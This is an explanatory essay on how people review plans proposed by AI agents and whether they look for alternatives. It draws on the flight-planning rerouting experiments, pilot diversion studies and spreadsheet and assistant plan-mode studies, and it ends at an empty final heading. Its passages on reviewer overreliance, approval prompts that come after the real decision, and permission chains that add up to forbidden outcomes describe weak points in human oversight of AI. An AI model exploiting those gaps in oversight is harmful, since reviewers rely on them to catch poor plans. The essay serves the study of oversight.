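# How People Review AI-Proposed Plans and Whether They Consider Alternatives

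## What it means to review a plan proposed by an AI

Some AI systems set out what they are going to do before they do it, and a person then approves the plan, changes it or turns it down. Coding agents, programs that read and edit a software project largely on their own, are a familiar example. Suppose a developer runs a web shop whose order-history page takes eight seconds to load, and she asks an agent to make it fast. The agent reads the code and comes back with five steps:

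1. Add a caching service, a program that keeps ready-made results in memory.
2. Write a function that stores each customer's order list in the cache.
3. Change the page so that it reads the cache first and goes to the database only if the cache is empty.
4. Clear a customer's stored list whenever one of their orders changes.
5. Write tests for steps 2 to 4.

The agent has not yet changed any files. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the developer would now see a short menu. Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* lists two ways to approve the plan. She can let the agent continue in "auto mode", where a second model reviews its actions in her place, or she can check each edit herself. She can also tell the agent to keep planning and say what to change, or open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. xAI's *Plan mode* describes much the same choices for its coding agent: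 approve, request changes, comment on a line, or quit.

In *plan mode*, an agent presents a plan for approval before it changes anything. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, list Cursor, Cline and VSCode's agent among the tools that have a plan mode. They write that programmers use it to control the agent's approach and see its edits in advance, and that it lets them catch wrong assumptions early.

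A *plan* is a proposed series of steps towards a goal, which a person sees before some or all of the steps happen. The *reviewer* is whoever can approve, change or reject it. A pilot who gets a new route from a flight-planning computer is a reviewer in the same sense as the developer.

### How a plan differs from a prediction

Much AI advice answers a single question, such as whether a hotel review is fake or an invoice looks fraudulent. The person checks one claim, and the alternative is obvious because a review that isn't fake is genuine. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe the field's main conceptual step as a move "from predicting an answer to selecting an intervention". An intervention has many alternatives that nobody has listed.

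To fix the slow page, the developer could instead use a different caching service, or keep the stored lists for an hour and skip the clearing in step 4. She could also make the database search faster, or show ten orders at a time instead of all of them at once. Each of these is an *alternative*, another plan that could reach the same goal. A *class of alternatives* is a set of plans that share one basic approach. Plans that involve a cache are one class, and plans that speed up the database search are another. *Exploration* is how many alternatives, and how many classes of them, a reviewer works out before deciding. A developer who compares three caching services has looked at three alternatives in one class.

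The steps of a plan also depend on each other. Step 3 is useless if step 2 stores the wrong thing, and step 4 has to cover every way an order can change. If refunds run through a separate piece of code that the agent overlooked, customers will see out-of-date orders, even though each of the five steps looks sensible on its own. Zhu and Cai describe a related problem with permissions, in which a sequence of software tool calls can produce a forbidden outcome even though each call is allowed. The tests in step 5 may not catch the missing refunds, because tests cover only part of what a program should do, and an agent that writes its own tests can repeat its mistaken assumptions in them. Small chances of error also add up over a plan. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the whole plan has about a 77% chance of being right.

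Even if the agent had remembered refunds and the plan contained no errors, it could still be a poor choice. Suppose the page is slow because the database reads through every order to find those of one customer. An index, a lookup structure that the database keeps for a column, would fix this with one line of code. The caching plan also reduces the loading time, but it gives the shop another service to run and could show customers stale information in a new way. The developer could check all five steps and find no mistake, because the plan is worse only in comparison with an alternative that is not on her screen.

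### Will it work, is it what I want, is there a better one?

A reviewer can ask whether the plan will work, whether it does what she wants, and whether there is a better one. To judge whether it will work, she needs the plan and some knowledge of the code. To judge whether it does what she wants, she needs the plan and her own aims, which she knows better than the agent does. To judge whether there is a better plan, she also needs an alternative to compare it with, which someone has to produce.

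In a careful review, the developer might read the five steps, think of refunds, and add them to step 4. She remembers that customers complain when a delivery status is out of date, so she adds that too. She asks for a test of both and approves the plan. Her review is competent, and the shop gets a fast page that shows correct orders, but the index never comes up.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate their plan mode for spreadsheets with a story about a user called Khushi, who wants a household budget. She deletes a debt payments category she does not need from the plan, asks for a chart, runs the plan as far as step 4 to check that it is on track, and then lets it finish. All her corrections concern whether the plan does what she wants. The story was invented to show the tool's features, so it is not evidence of how people behave, but it fairly illustrates what an editable list of steps encourages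 them to do. The tool's agent is also instructed to keep plans to seven one-sentence steps and to leave out low-level detail, which makes plans easy to read but hides some of what determines whether they will work.

Every menu choice that Anthropic and xAI list also applies to the plan already on the screen, and none lets the developer directly request a second plan built on a different approach. She can type that request after choosing to keep planning, but she has to think of it first. Zhu and Cai warn that an approval prompt can come after the meaningful decision has been made. In the web shop, that decision was to use a cache, and the agent made it before writing step 1.

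The difference also affects how researchers measure review. To test whether reviewers notice that a plan will not work, a researcher can insert a known flaw, called a *seeded fault*, and count how many people catch it. A sound but second-best plan has no flaw to catch, so the researcher has to know of a better plan and see whether reviewers look for it.

### Stopping at the first good plan

*Satisficing* is economists' and psychologists' term for taking the first option that is good enough. It comes from Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) contrasted it with the classical model of rational choice, in which the decision-maker knows all the alternatives, can compute the consequences of each, and can compare those consequences on one scale. Real decision-makers have to search for alternatives. In Simon's account, they form an aspiration,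 an idea of how good an option they ought to find, and take the first option that meets it. With experience, the aspiration rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce.

A natural standard for someone reviewing an AI's plan is that it works and does what she asked. The caching plan met that standard, so the developer stopped looking. On this reading, she was not careless, because she applied a sensible stopping rule that does not require asking whether there is a better plan.

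Accepting the first adequate plan is often reasonable. If the task is to rename a button, the best possible plan is hardly better than the first adequate one. A mediocre choice also does little harm if it is easy to undo, and coding agents' changes often are, because version control, the system that records every change to a project's files, can usually restore the old ones. A caching service that other parts of the shop have come to depend on is harder to remove. Searching for a better plan also takes time. The textbook rule is to keep looking as long as the expected gain exceeds the effort: a one-in-four chance of finding a plan that saves eight hours of upkeep is worth up to two hours of looking. Simon objected that people making complicated decisions cannot estimate such numbers, which is why they fall back on an aspiration.

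An AI that writes plans changes this calculation somewhat. The reviewer gets the first plan with almost no effort, and it may arrive before she has thought about how good a plan to expect. To get a second, she has to type a sentence, wait briefly, and then read the new plan and compare it with the first. The effort of searching is therefore a weaker reason for her to stop looking than it is for someone who must invent each alternative unaided, though it still applies when comparing plans is the slow part.

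The first plan also implies a view of what the problem is. Simon describes a study he did with Dearborn in which executives read the same business case and named the company's main problem. Sales and accounting executives saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation. Similarly, a five-step caching plan presents a slow page as a caching problem, and a developer who accepts that description will look only for other caching fixes.

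### Five ways a review can go wrong

*Anchoring* is when a person's final judgement stays too close to the first value or proposal they saw. A developer who swaps one caching service for another and shortens the storage time has revised an AI's plan but stayed close to it.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking it yourself. For example, a reviewer might ask a junior colleague why an online shop needs a whole new service, but not ask an AI agent that proposes the same thing.

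*Overreliance* means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong or worse than an available alternative. Approving the caching plan when a one-line index would do is overreliance, even though the plan works.

*Early commitment* means settling on a plan, whether the agent's or the reviewer's own, before comparing alternatives. For example, a developer who decides to use a cache before she opens the agent has committed early, and she will treat the agent's five steps only as confirmation of her decision.

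*Overconfidence* is being more certain of one's judgements than their accuracy warrants. A reviewer is overconfident if she feels 95% sure that no simpler fix exists but is right in only 60% of such cases.

Research on AI advice usually defines overreliance more narrowly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines it as accepting incorrect advice and attributes it to complacency or automation bias. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice. The review classifies each piece of advice as either correct or incorrect. By that standard, the caching plan is correct advice and the developer relied on it appropriately, which is why the definition for plans has to mention the available alternative.

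### Where the evidence comes from

In experiments relevant to plan review, researchers have studied pilots judging whole flight routes, clinicians using decision aids, software developers, and people working with AI agents on the web or in spreadsheets. The flight-planning experiments and the few studies of plan modes are closest to the developer's situation. Most of the others asked people for single judgements.

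*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose among predefined options, and only about 10% from tasks with an open-ended product. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after input from the AI, so people acted as reviewers, but they rarely reviewed a plan. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23.

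One experiment in that pool suggests why. The AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the two together. At identifying birds in pictures, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the two together reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If that holds for plans, a developer who could not have fixed the page herself will struggle to judge how the agent proposes to fix it.

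The overall pattern is the same for newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, though only 171 results allowed that comparison. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the human audits were small, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

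What these experiments leave out is easiest to see in a formal model. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, treat a person who must choose between two answers, 1 and 0, as weighing three ratios:

odds of answering 1 = (evidence)^α × (AI's output)^β × (prior belief)^γ

Each ratio measures how strongly that item favours 1 over 0, and an unbiased person has all three exponents equal to 1. Anchoring on the AI means that β, the exponent on the AI's ratio, is greater than 1. Suppose the evidence favours 0 by three to one, the AI's output favours 1 by two to one, and the prior is even. If β is 1, the odds are 1/3 × 2, or 2/3, and the person answers 0. If β is 2, the odds are 1/3 × 4, or 4/3, and the person sides with the AI. The formula compares only these two given answers, so it cannot represent an index that the developer never thought of, whatever the exponents.

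In plan mode, the reviewer also sees the AI's proposal first, whereas in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, at least part of the procedure had people decide before seeing the AI's advice. Deciding first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, an interface rule that makes people think before they can see or accept the AI's answer. A plan may therefore influence its reviewer more than those experiments suggest. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used lay people, whereas a coding agent's plan usually goes to someone who knows the project.

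A few experiments come closer to studying plans, though none does so fully. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) includes planning a one-day trip alongside grammar checks and questions about pictures. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) covers a series of linked decisions, but only in one toy game about containing wildfires.

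Applying the single-judgement results to plans is therefore an inference. It is safer when the question is whether people notice that a plan will not work, since that is fairly similar to noticing that a prediction is wrong. It is less safe when the question is whether they look for a better plan, because people choosing among predefined options never had to come up with an option themselves.

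## How a suggested plan changes the search for alternatives

Pilots who have to reroute a flight in the air are not given a list of options. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) used this task to study how people's search for routes changes when a computer proposes one. The computer was a route optimiser on an early-1990s Macintosh, which is very different from a coding agent, but the pilots reviewed whole plans and could draw up others, and the researchers recorded which plans they looked at.

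### Thirty pilots and three versions of one tool

The 30 pilots came from eight airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Each sat in front of two screens. One showed a map with the aircraft, its route and the weather, either current or forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed the legs of a route and compared time, fuel and distance for up to four plans. Ten pilots, picked at random, used each version of the tool:

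- *Sketching only.* The pilot drew a route by clicking from one navigation point to the next, and the computer filled in altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
- *Route on request.* The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- *Automatic route.* The pilot had both tools, but the computer also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case opened. It had searched for a route with no turbulence and no rain.

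The automatic version is the closest to plan mode, since a complete plan is on the screen before the reviewer has done anything.

After about an hour and a half of training, every pilot worked through the same four storm cases in the same order, thinking aloud. The researchers counted a route as explored in detail only if it was on the screen as a flight plan. They also sorted routes into classes, such as north or south of the storm. This measure leaves out any route a pilot considered but never put on the screen. In Case 1, for example, one pilot talked about the tailwinds on a southern route but never drew one, so he counts as having explored only one class.

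### When the computer's route was good

In Case 1, a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago, ran into a solid line of thunderstorms too tall to fly over. All 30 pilots went north of it. Four of the ten sketchers first drew routes on both sides of the storm, and none of the other 20 pilots did. Eighteen of those 20 chose the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm, but only two sketchers did. Six sketchers stayed further north because, according to their comments, they were wondering what would happen if the storm moved.

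Layton and colleagues consider both routes reasonable, so the narrower search did no harm here. Sketching had a drawback, because two of the sketchers left the original route later than they could have and burned extra fuel.

In Case 2, from Oakland to Joliet, the computer clearly helped. The storm looked smaller on its southern side, but a southern route met headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Nine of the ten pilots who could request a route from the computer went north, as did all ten who were given one automatically.

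Better checking does not explain that result. Three sketchers never opened the wind display, compared with seven pilots in the on-request group. Nearly all of them still went the right way, because the computer had found a good route. A lack of alternatives does not explain the sketchers' mistakes either. Eight of the ten had drawn routes on both sides, so at least two of the four who went south had a northern route on the screen when they decided.

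### When the computer's route was poor

The researchers designed Case 3 so that the computer's automatic suggestion would be bad. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area and changing unpredictably, but the computer treated the forecast as certain. With its default limits, it found an eastern route that passed between two severe storms, which could easily have merged. A western route was better, and the computer would find one if the pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain.

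One of the ten sketchers chose the poor eastern route, as did three pilots in the on-request group and four in the automatic group. The records show that nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group had routes of more than one class on the screen, so at least three of the four who chose the eastern route had an alternative from another class. Most of the four therefore did not just see a route, trust it and stop looking.

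One of the four compared the time and fuel of the suggested route with those of the original route before he looked at any weather. He then sketched a western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for the last third of it, rejected it for that reason alone and went back to the eastern route. In the debriefing he said he would prefer the western one. Layton and colleagues found the same sequence in several pilots who used the automatic version. Once these pilots had ruled out the western route, they saw no third possibility and accepted the computer's suggestion by default.

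The breadth of search in the four cases looks like this:

| Pilots (of 10) who explored more than one class of routes | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

The automatic group explored least, or tied for least, in the first two cases and most in the last two. Part of this may come from how the researchers counted exploration. A pilot with an automatic route already had one class on the screen and needed to add only one route, whereas a sketcher had to draw two. Drawing was hard in Case 3, where two sketchers made six attempts each before they settled on a route. The eastern route may also have looked doubtful enough to make people search for alternatives.

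Exploring more alternatives did not go with better choices. In Case 3, the on-request group explored least and the automatic group most, but about the same number of pilots in each chose the poor route. Case 4 had no poor route. There was an isolated storm near Dallas, on the way from Albuquerque to New Orleans. Passing north of it saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, while passing south avoided the storm's path. Seven pilots in the automatic group took the computer's northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups. The pilots mostly differed in how they weighed fuel against caution.

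### What the pilots were looking at

Layton and colleagues explain their results by what each version of the tool made pilots look at, and when. In Case 1, their clearest example, the route around the north of the storm included a navigation point where a pilot could either turn towards his destination, passing close to the forecast storm, or stay north for one more leg. Sketchers built their routes leg by leg, so they had to zoom in and choose at that point. They could see how close the short cut came to the storm, which led them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who got a finished route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine, and never faced that choice.

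The records of which displays the pilots opened fit this explanation. All ten sketchers opened the display of jet routes, the "highways" that connect navigation points, while only five pilots in the automatic group did. But nine of the ten pilots in the on-request group also opened it, and nine of that group's ten pilots accepted the computer's route. So having the display open was not enough. According to the researchers, a pilot had to be using it to pick his next leg.

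The same explanation applies to the automatic group in Case 3. The pilots who took the eastern route gave no sign of asking whether the storms on either side of it might grow or move. Sketching did not reliably prevent this. The one sketcher who chose the eastern route did so without a suggestion. At each point he picked the next leg that kept him away from the nearest storm. Looking at the route close up had revealed a risk in Case 1, but here it kept him from comparing east with west, which was the main decision.

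This is why Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" a shallow label. It fits the four pilots, who accepted a route that was worse than an available alternative, but it doesn't explain why they accepted it. They had not followed the computer blindly, since they had produced and evaluated alternatives. The label also does little to help a designer choose a remedy. A warning that the computer makes mistakes might help if pilots trust it too much, but if they didn't look closely at the gap between two storms, the tool has to make them look there.

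*Enroute Flight Planning* (Smith and McCoy, 1991), an interim report on the project, provides further support. After the four cases, the researchers asked each pilot to evaluate all the routes, including those he had not explored. All four pilots in the automatic group who had taken the eastern route now called it a very poor choice. They evidently knew enough to reject it but had not applied that knowledge when choosing a route. A debriefing is an easy test, though, because asking a pilot about a route he rejected already gives him a hint.

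### How much ten pilots per group can show

Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same experiment, that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". That ratio compares four poor choices out of ten with one out of ten, so it rests on a difference of three pilots.

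Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the version of the tool made no difference. Five of the 20 pilots in the two groups took the poor route. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n, the probability that four or five of them would fall in the automatic group by luck is:

[C(10,4) × C(10,1) + C(10,5) × C(10,0)] / C(20,5) = (2,100 + 252) / 15,504 ≈ 0.15

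Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this probability to about 0.30. Since one pilot in the sketching group chose the poor route, seven of the ten in the automatic group would have had to choose it for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The difference between four pilots in the automatic group and three in the on-request group is far from statistically significant.

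The count of three is a little uncertain. In the interim report, Smith and McCoy reported that none of the nine on-request pilots had chosen the poor route, but the final count was three out of ten. Only one more pilot can have joined the group between the two counts, so the researchers must have counted at least two earlier choices differently. Perhaps the interim figure included only pilots who later disowned their choice.

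The evidence from Case 1 is much stronger. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.008 for the difference in exploration (four of ten against none of 20) and about 0.0003 for the difference in who chose the computer's route (two of ten against 18 of 20). These results establish that a computer's route strongly affects which plan experts choose, and that they may draw fewer alternatives when the route looks sound. The claim that it also leads them into bad plans rests mostly on the think-aloud records and debriefings. Those records are detailed and consistent, but a pilot who silently considered and dismissed a risk would look the same in them as one who never thought of it. The explanation for Case 1 was also developed after the results were known. Layton and colleagues had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they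 admit they did not foresee that sketchers would stay further north.

### The same experiment with dispatchers

In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers replacing the pilots and changed nothing else. Dispatchers also do this kind of work, planning and following flights from the ground.

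Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, then drew on both groups, 57 people in all. A system is *brittle* if it works well in the situations its designers had in mind and fails in others, as the route finder did once the forecast became unreliable. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person. Smith, McCoy and Layton conclude that this safeguard can fail, because a suggestion that arrives early in someone's own evaluation affects how they see the situation and judge other solutions. A poor suggestion can strongly push them towards a poor decision.

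The conclusion covers pilots and dispatchers together, with no separate figure for how many dispatchers chose the eastern route. It extends the finding to a second profession but does not establish how often people choose a poor suggestion.

The experiment is better evidence about the effect of having a computer's route at all than about the effect of when it appears. Of the three versions, the on-request and automatic ones differ most directly in timing, because one group had to ask for a route and the other had it from the start. Pilots made three poor choices with the on-request version and four with the automatic one. However, some on-request pilots asked for a route almost at once, after only a brief look at the weather, so the two groups may not have differed much in when they saw it.

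### Starting from the recommendation or from the situation

Thirty years later, a team in Germany tested a way of helping pilots without proposing a plan. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, put 32 professional pilots in a simulated Airbus A320 and had them choose where to land when they could not reach their destination. A tablet listed nearby airports with their runways, weather and flying time. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

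- The baseline version had only the list.
- The recommendation version also marked up to three suggested airports once an emergency had begun.
- The continuous-support version recommended nothing, but from normal flight onwards it highlighted possible problems at each airport in yellow or red.
- The combined version gave highlights during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The researchers wanted to know whether the pilots reasoned backward or forward. In *backward reasoning*, a person starts from the proposed answer and checks for evidence against it. In *forward reasoning*, a person starts from the situation and works towards an answer, using a recommendation only later, if at all, to confirm or challenge that answer. The pilot in Case 3 who compared the computer's route with the original before looking at the weather was reasoning backward, although Layton and colleagues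 did not use the term.

The difference was clearest when a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Five of the eight pilots with continuous support used a plan they had prepared while the flight was still normal. In the combined group, six of eight used the recommendation to confirm a choice they already had in mind, compared with two of eight in the recommendation-only group. Pilots in that group more often took the first airport on the list and looked for objections to it.

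However, forward reasoning did not lead pilots to search more widely. Six of the eight pilots with continuous support considered only the nearest airport, because the patient could not wait. It also did not change the outcome, since 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca. Pilots in the combined group decided about 80 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

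In another scenario, the system's recommendation looked sound but had a flaw. About an hour before landing, the pilots learned that Hamburg airport had closed. The system recommended Hanover, the usual substitute, without accounting for traffic from all the other Hamburg flights that also needed somewhere to land. Any pilot who brought up traffic learned that Hanover was filling up, so those who still chose Hanover had not considered traffic.

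One of the eight baseline pilots chose Hanover, compared with six who had recommendations, four who had continuous support and three who had both. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for recommendations against the baseline. Their test is one-sided, so it looks only for an increase, but the two-sided value is about 0.04. This result is stronger statistical evidence than Case 3 that recommending a poor option leads more experts to choose it. The increases for the other two versions could easily be due to chance.

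As in the storm case, the pilots who were misled by the recommendation had still looked for alternatives. All eight in the recommendation group thought of other airports themselves, mostly by asking what the airline preferred or by looking for familiar names. Six still chose Hanover. The two who considered the traffic had ignored the recommendations and worked out the problem themselves.

Two details complicate this result. Pilots who asked for the airline's preference heard that it favoured Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf, so the computer was not the only source suggesting Hanover. Of the seven baseline pilots who avoided Hanover, five gave traffic as a reason and two simply preferred Berlin. Counting only pilots who gave traffic as a reason leaves five of eight in the baseline group and two of eight with recommendations, which is no longer a significant difference. The evidence that recommendations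 made Hanover more popular is therefore stronger than the evidence that they stopped pilots from thinking about traffic.

The advantage of continuous support over recommendations is also unproven. In groups of eight, pilots made six poor choices with recommendations and four with continuous support, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The highlights also influenced pilots. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and several pilots who saw the mark found it hard to ignore, even though they knew the runway was fine. One said this was why he had "looked a bit at Hanover". Baseline pilots dismissed the wet runway in a few words or did not mention it. That fits Layton and colleagues' view that a display can change a decision by changing what people attend to, whether or not it proposes a plan.

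### Searching with a helper

The flight studies provide little evidence about how long people keep searching, since few pilots drew more than a handful of routes. *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (Gurney, Miller and Pynadath, 2023) measured this directly with a much more artificial task. Participants tuned two on-screen dials with 24 positions each, which gave 576 combinations. Each combination had a hidden value that they could learn only by trying it. Nearby combinations had similar values, so the task was like looking for the highest peak of a mountain range in fog. Participants could stop whenever they liked and earned a bonus for a good final choice.

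The analysis covers 397 people recruited online, who each completed two tasks alone and then two with an AI helper that controlled the right-hand dial. They tried an average of 43.2 settings in the two solo tasks and 30.4 in the two with the helper. Their scores, adjusted for how good the average setting was, fell by about 3%.

Nearly all of the drop in searching was in fine-tuning. Gurney and colleagues counted a try as exploring if it was more than two steps from anything the person had seen before, and as fine-tuning otherwise. The number of exploring tries hardly changed, at 13.4 when people worked alone and 13.6 with the AI helper. The researchers suggest that people left the fine-tuning to the AI.

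The set-up may explain some of this. The solo tasks always came first, so boredom could account for part of the drop. But the number of tries fell by about five when the helper was introduced, compared with a fall of less than two between the first and second solo tasks and about one between the two tasks with the helper. The helper also compared two combinations each time the person submitted a setting, so 30 tries could cover about 60 combinations, and stopping sooner was partly sensible. Because the helper moved one of the dials, sometimes by large jumps, it may have done some of the exploring itself. It was also designed to accept worse settings occasionally early on, so the lower scores may not be entirely due to the people.

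How the task was described also mattered. Half the participants were trying to gain points and half to avoid losing them. With the AI helper, people trying to gain points tested about six fewer settings and scored as well as before. People trying to avoid losses tested about 20 fewer and stopped too soon, so their scores fell.

The effect of a computer's help on the number of alternatives people consider varies across the experiments. In Case 1 of the storm study, pilots who could get a route from the computer drew fewer routes. In Case 3, those who got one automatically drew more classes of routes. Pilots diverting from Hamburg thought of their own airports whether or not they had a recommendation, and people tuning dials made as many distant tries as before. This variation matters if the number of alternatives is used as a sign of careful review. The pilots with an automatic route in Case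 3 would count as the most careful group in the experiment by that measure, but four of the ten chose to fly between two severe thunderstorms.

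## How people review the plans of today's AI agents

Pilots in the storm experiment could draw an alternative route on the same map as the computer's. People reviewing an AI agent's plan today usually get a short list of written steps and have to type any changes they want. In February 2026, Kumar and colleagues watched 24 people do this with their plan mode for Microsoft Excel.

### A plan mode for spreadsheets

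The participants used spreadsheets regularly and knew formulas, but almost none had used a spreadsheet agent before. Each did one task in plan mode and a similar one in "act mode", in which the same agent starts editing the workbook as soon as it gets a request. Some built a household budget and a personal schedule. Others searched a large table for their next holiday or a film to watch. They had about 15 minutes per task and thought aloud while a researcher watched on a video call.

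In plan mode, the agent asked questions about the task and then proposed a plan. Ten of the 24 participants changed that first plan, only two of them by editing the steps in the plan pane. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the share who change a plan is about 24% to 61%. Six participants used a button that runs only the first few steps. Fourteen praised the ability to edit or rearrange the steps, though most of them never used it. Kumar and colleagues call this "control without action" and think it has some value in itself.

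The researchers also traced where people's requirements came from. In the budget and schedule tasks, a requirement was a new kind of information the person wanted in the workbook, such as a category of expenses. In the other two tasks, it was a criterion for filtering or sorting the data.

| What prompted a new requirement | Plan mode | Act mode |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own initiative | 46% | 64% |
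| A question from the agent | 37% | 1% |
| Seeing the plan | 7% | – |
| Seeing the edited workbook | 10% | 35% |

Participants raised about 6.5 new requirements each in plan mode. Seeing the plan prompted 7% of these, or roughly one for every two people, and the agent's questions prompted five times as many. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions and later spent fewer turns refining the workbook (1.4 on average, compared with 2.2 in act mode). The whole task still took longer in plan mode, at 10.4 minutes compared with 8.8.

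The finished workbooks differed little between plan mode and act mode. The median budget had 9 features (types of content, such as income or taxes) in plan mode and 10.5 in act mode. People choosing a holiday or a film used a median of 4.5 columns of data in plan mode and 5 in act mode. In either mode, all but one or two participants were very satisfied with the result. However, the researchers counted what the workbooks contained and did not rate how well they worked, so the counts would not have shown whether one budget was better structured than another with the same contents.

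### Why few edits do not prove careless review

Fourteen of the 24 participants accepted the first plan unchanged, but they hadn't necessarily rubber-stamped it. Before seeing the plan, participants had answered an average of nearly four questions about what it should contain, so it was more likely to match what they wanted than a five-step plan generated from a developer's one-sentence request. The plans were also short and left out technical detail, which left people little to object to.

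Some participants may have preferred to see the finished workbook before asking for changes. A missing budget category is easy to add afterward, and many people only find out what they want from a spreadsheet by looking at one. Nine participants asked for changes to the finished workbook in both modes, and they were lukewarm about plan mode. One participant said that if working with an AI required so much planning, they might as well do the job without it.

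Leaving a plan unchanged is a mistake only if something is wrong with it. Kumar and colleagues did not plant faults in the plans or have anyone rate them independently. A participant who read all seven steps and agreed with them produced the same log as one who clicked "Execute Plan" without reading.

Kumar and colleagues suspect some automation bias, because the agent chose which questions to ask and how to do the work, and people mostly went along with both choices. The workbooks may therefore reflect the agent's priorities, but they would also look alike if everyone got what they wanted. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to know beforehand which plans are flawed.

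### Where editing helped and where it did harm

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with 248 people recruited online. The participants supervised a simulated assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023 that is far weaker than the models in current agents. Everyone worked through the same six errands in random order. The assistant's plans were sound for three errands and flawed for the other three.

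The researchers varied whether people could intervene in planning, execution, both or neither, with 60 to 64 people in each group. Those involved in planning could reword, add, delete or split steps. Those involved in execution saw each action before the assistant carried it out, and could approve it, comment on it or replace it with one they filled in themselves.

He and colleagues rated every plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the errand ended correctly. The table gives the rating of the assistant's original plan and the share of people in each group who got a correct result:

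| Errand | Original plan | Neither | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card debt | 3 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

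Editing helped with the currency exchange. The request was to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the assistant's plan put both transactions into one step. The assistant turned each main step into exactly one action, as the tutorial had explained, so it left out one of the transactions. The 121 people who could edit the plan were able to split the step in two, but only about 14 of them ended up with a correct result.

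For the alarms, by contrast, the assistant's plan was already right, and results were worse when people could edit it. When they could change neither the plan nor the actions, 95% got the correct alarms. This fell to 75% when they could edit only the plan, and the plan's average rating dropped from 5 to 4.3. Editing also lowered the average plan ratings for the flights, the trip to Japan and the TV repair.

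He and colleagues do not report which edits caused the harm. Deletion was the most common change made with the editing buttons (394 deletions, 183 additions and 126 splits), and deleting a step also removed all its sub-steps. Some participants complained that the plans were too detailed, and they may have deleted details, such as a date or a time, that the assistant needed later. The experiment also encouraged editing. Its tutorial taught people how to change a plan, and they earned a small bonus for every good plan, so they had some reason to think that even a perfect plan needed work.

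Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. This 86% seems much higher than the 42% in the spreadsheet study, but He and colleagues' participants had six plans to change instead of one. If everyone had the same chance p of editing any given plan, then:

1 − (1 − p)⁶ = 0.86, which gives p ≈ 0.28

If some people edit more readily than others, the average chance of editing would have to be somewhat higher to produce the same 86%. Either way, the two figures do not show that one group was more inclined to edit than the other.

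On average, the four groups did about equally well, with no statistically significant differences, but that average depends on the mix of errands. Without any checks during execution, editing gained ten percentage points on the currency exchange and lost 20 on the alarms. If those two errands were typical, letting people edit would help overall only if flawed plans were more than twice as common as sound ones. But these are only two errands, and the participants were handling a stranger's money and alarms. People planning their own budgets already know what they want, while participants exchanging currency had to work it out from a paragraph of instructions.

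Other researchers have found clearer benefits from human involvement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents did better with a person involved than on their own. Kumar and colleagues point out that Cocoa also lets people revise the plan partway through the work. Participants in their own study could not return to the plan once execution had begun, even if a failed step revealed a flaw in it.

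### Trust in flawed plans

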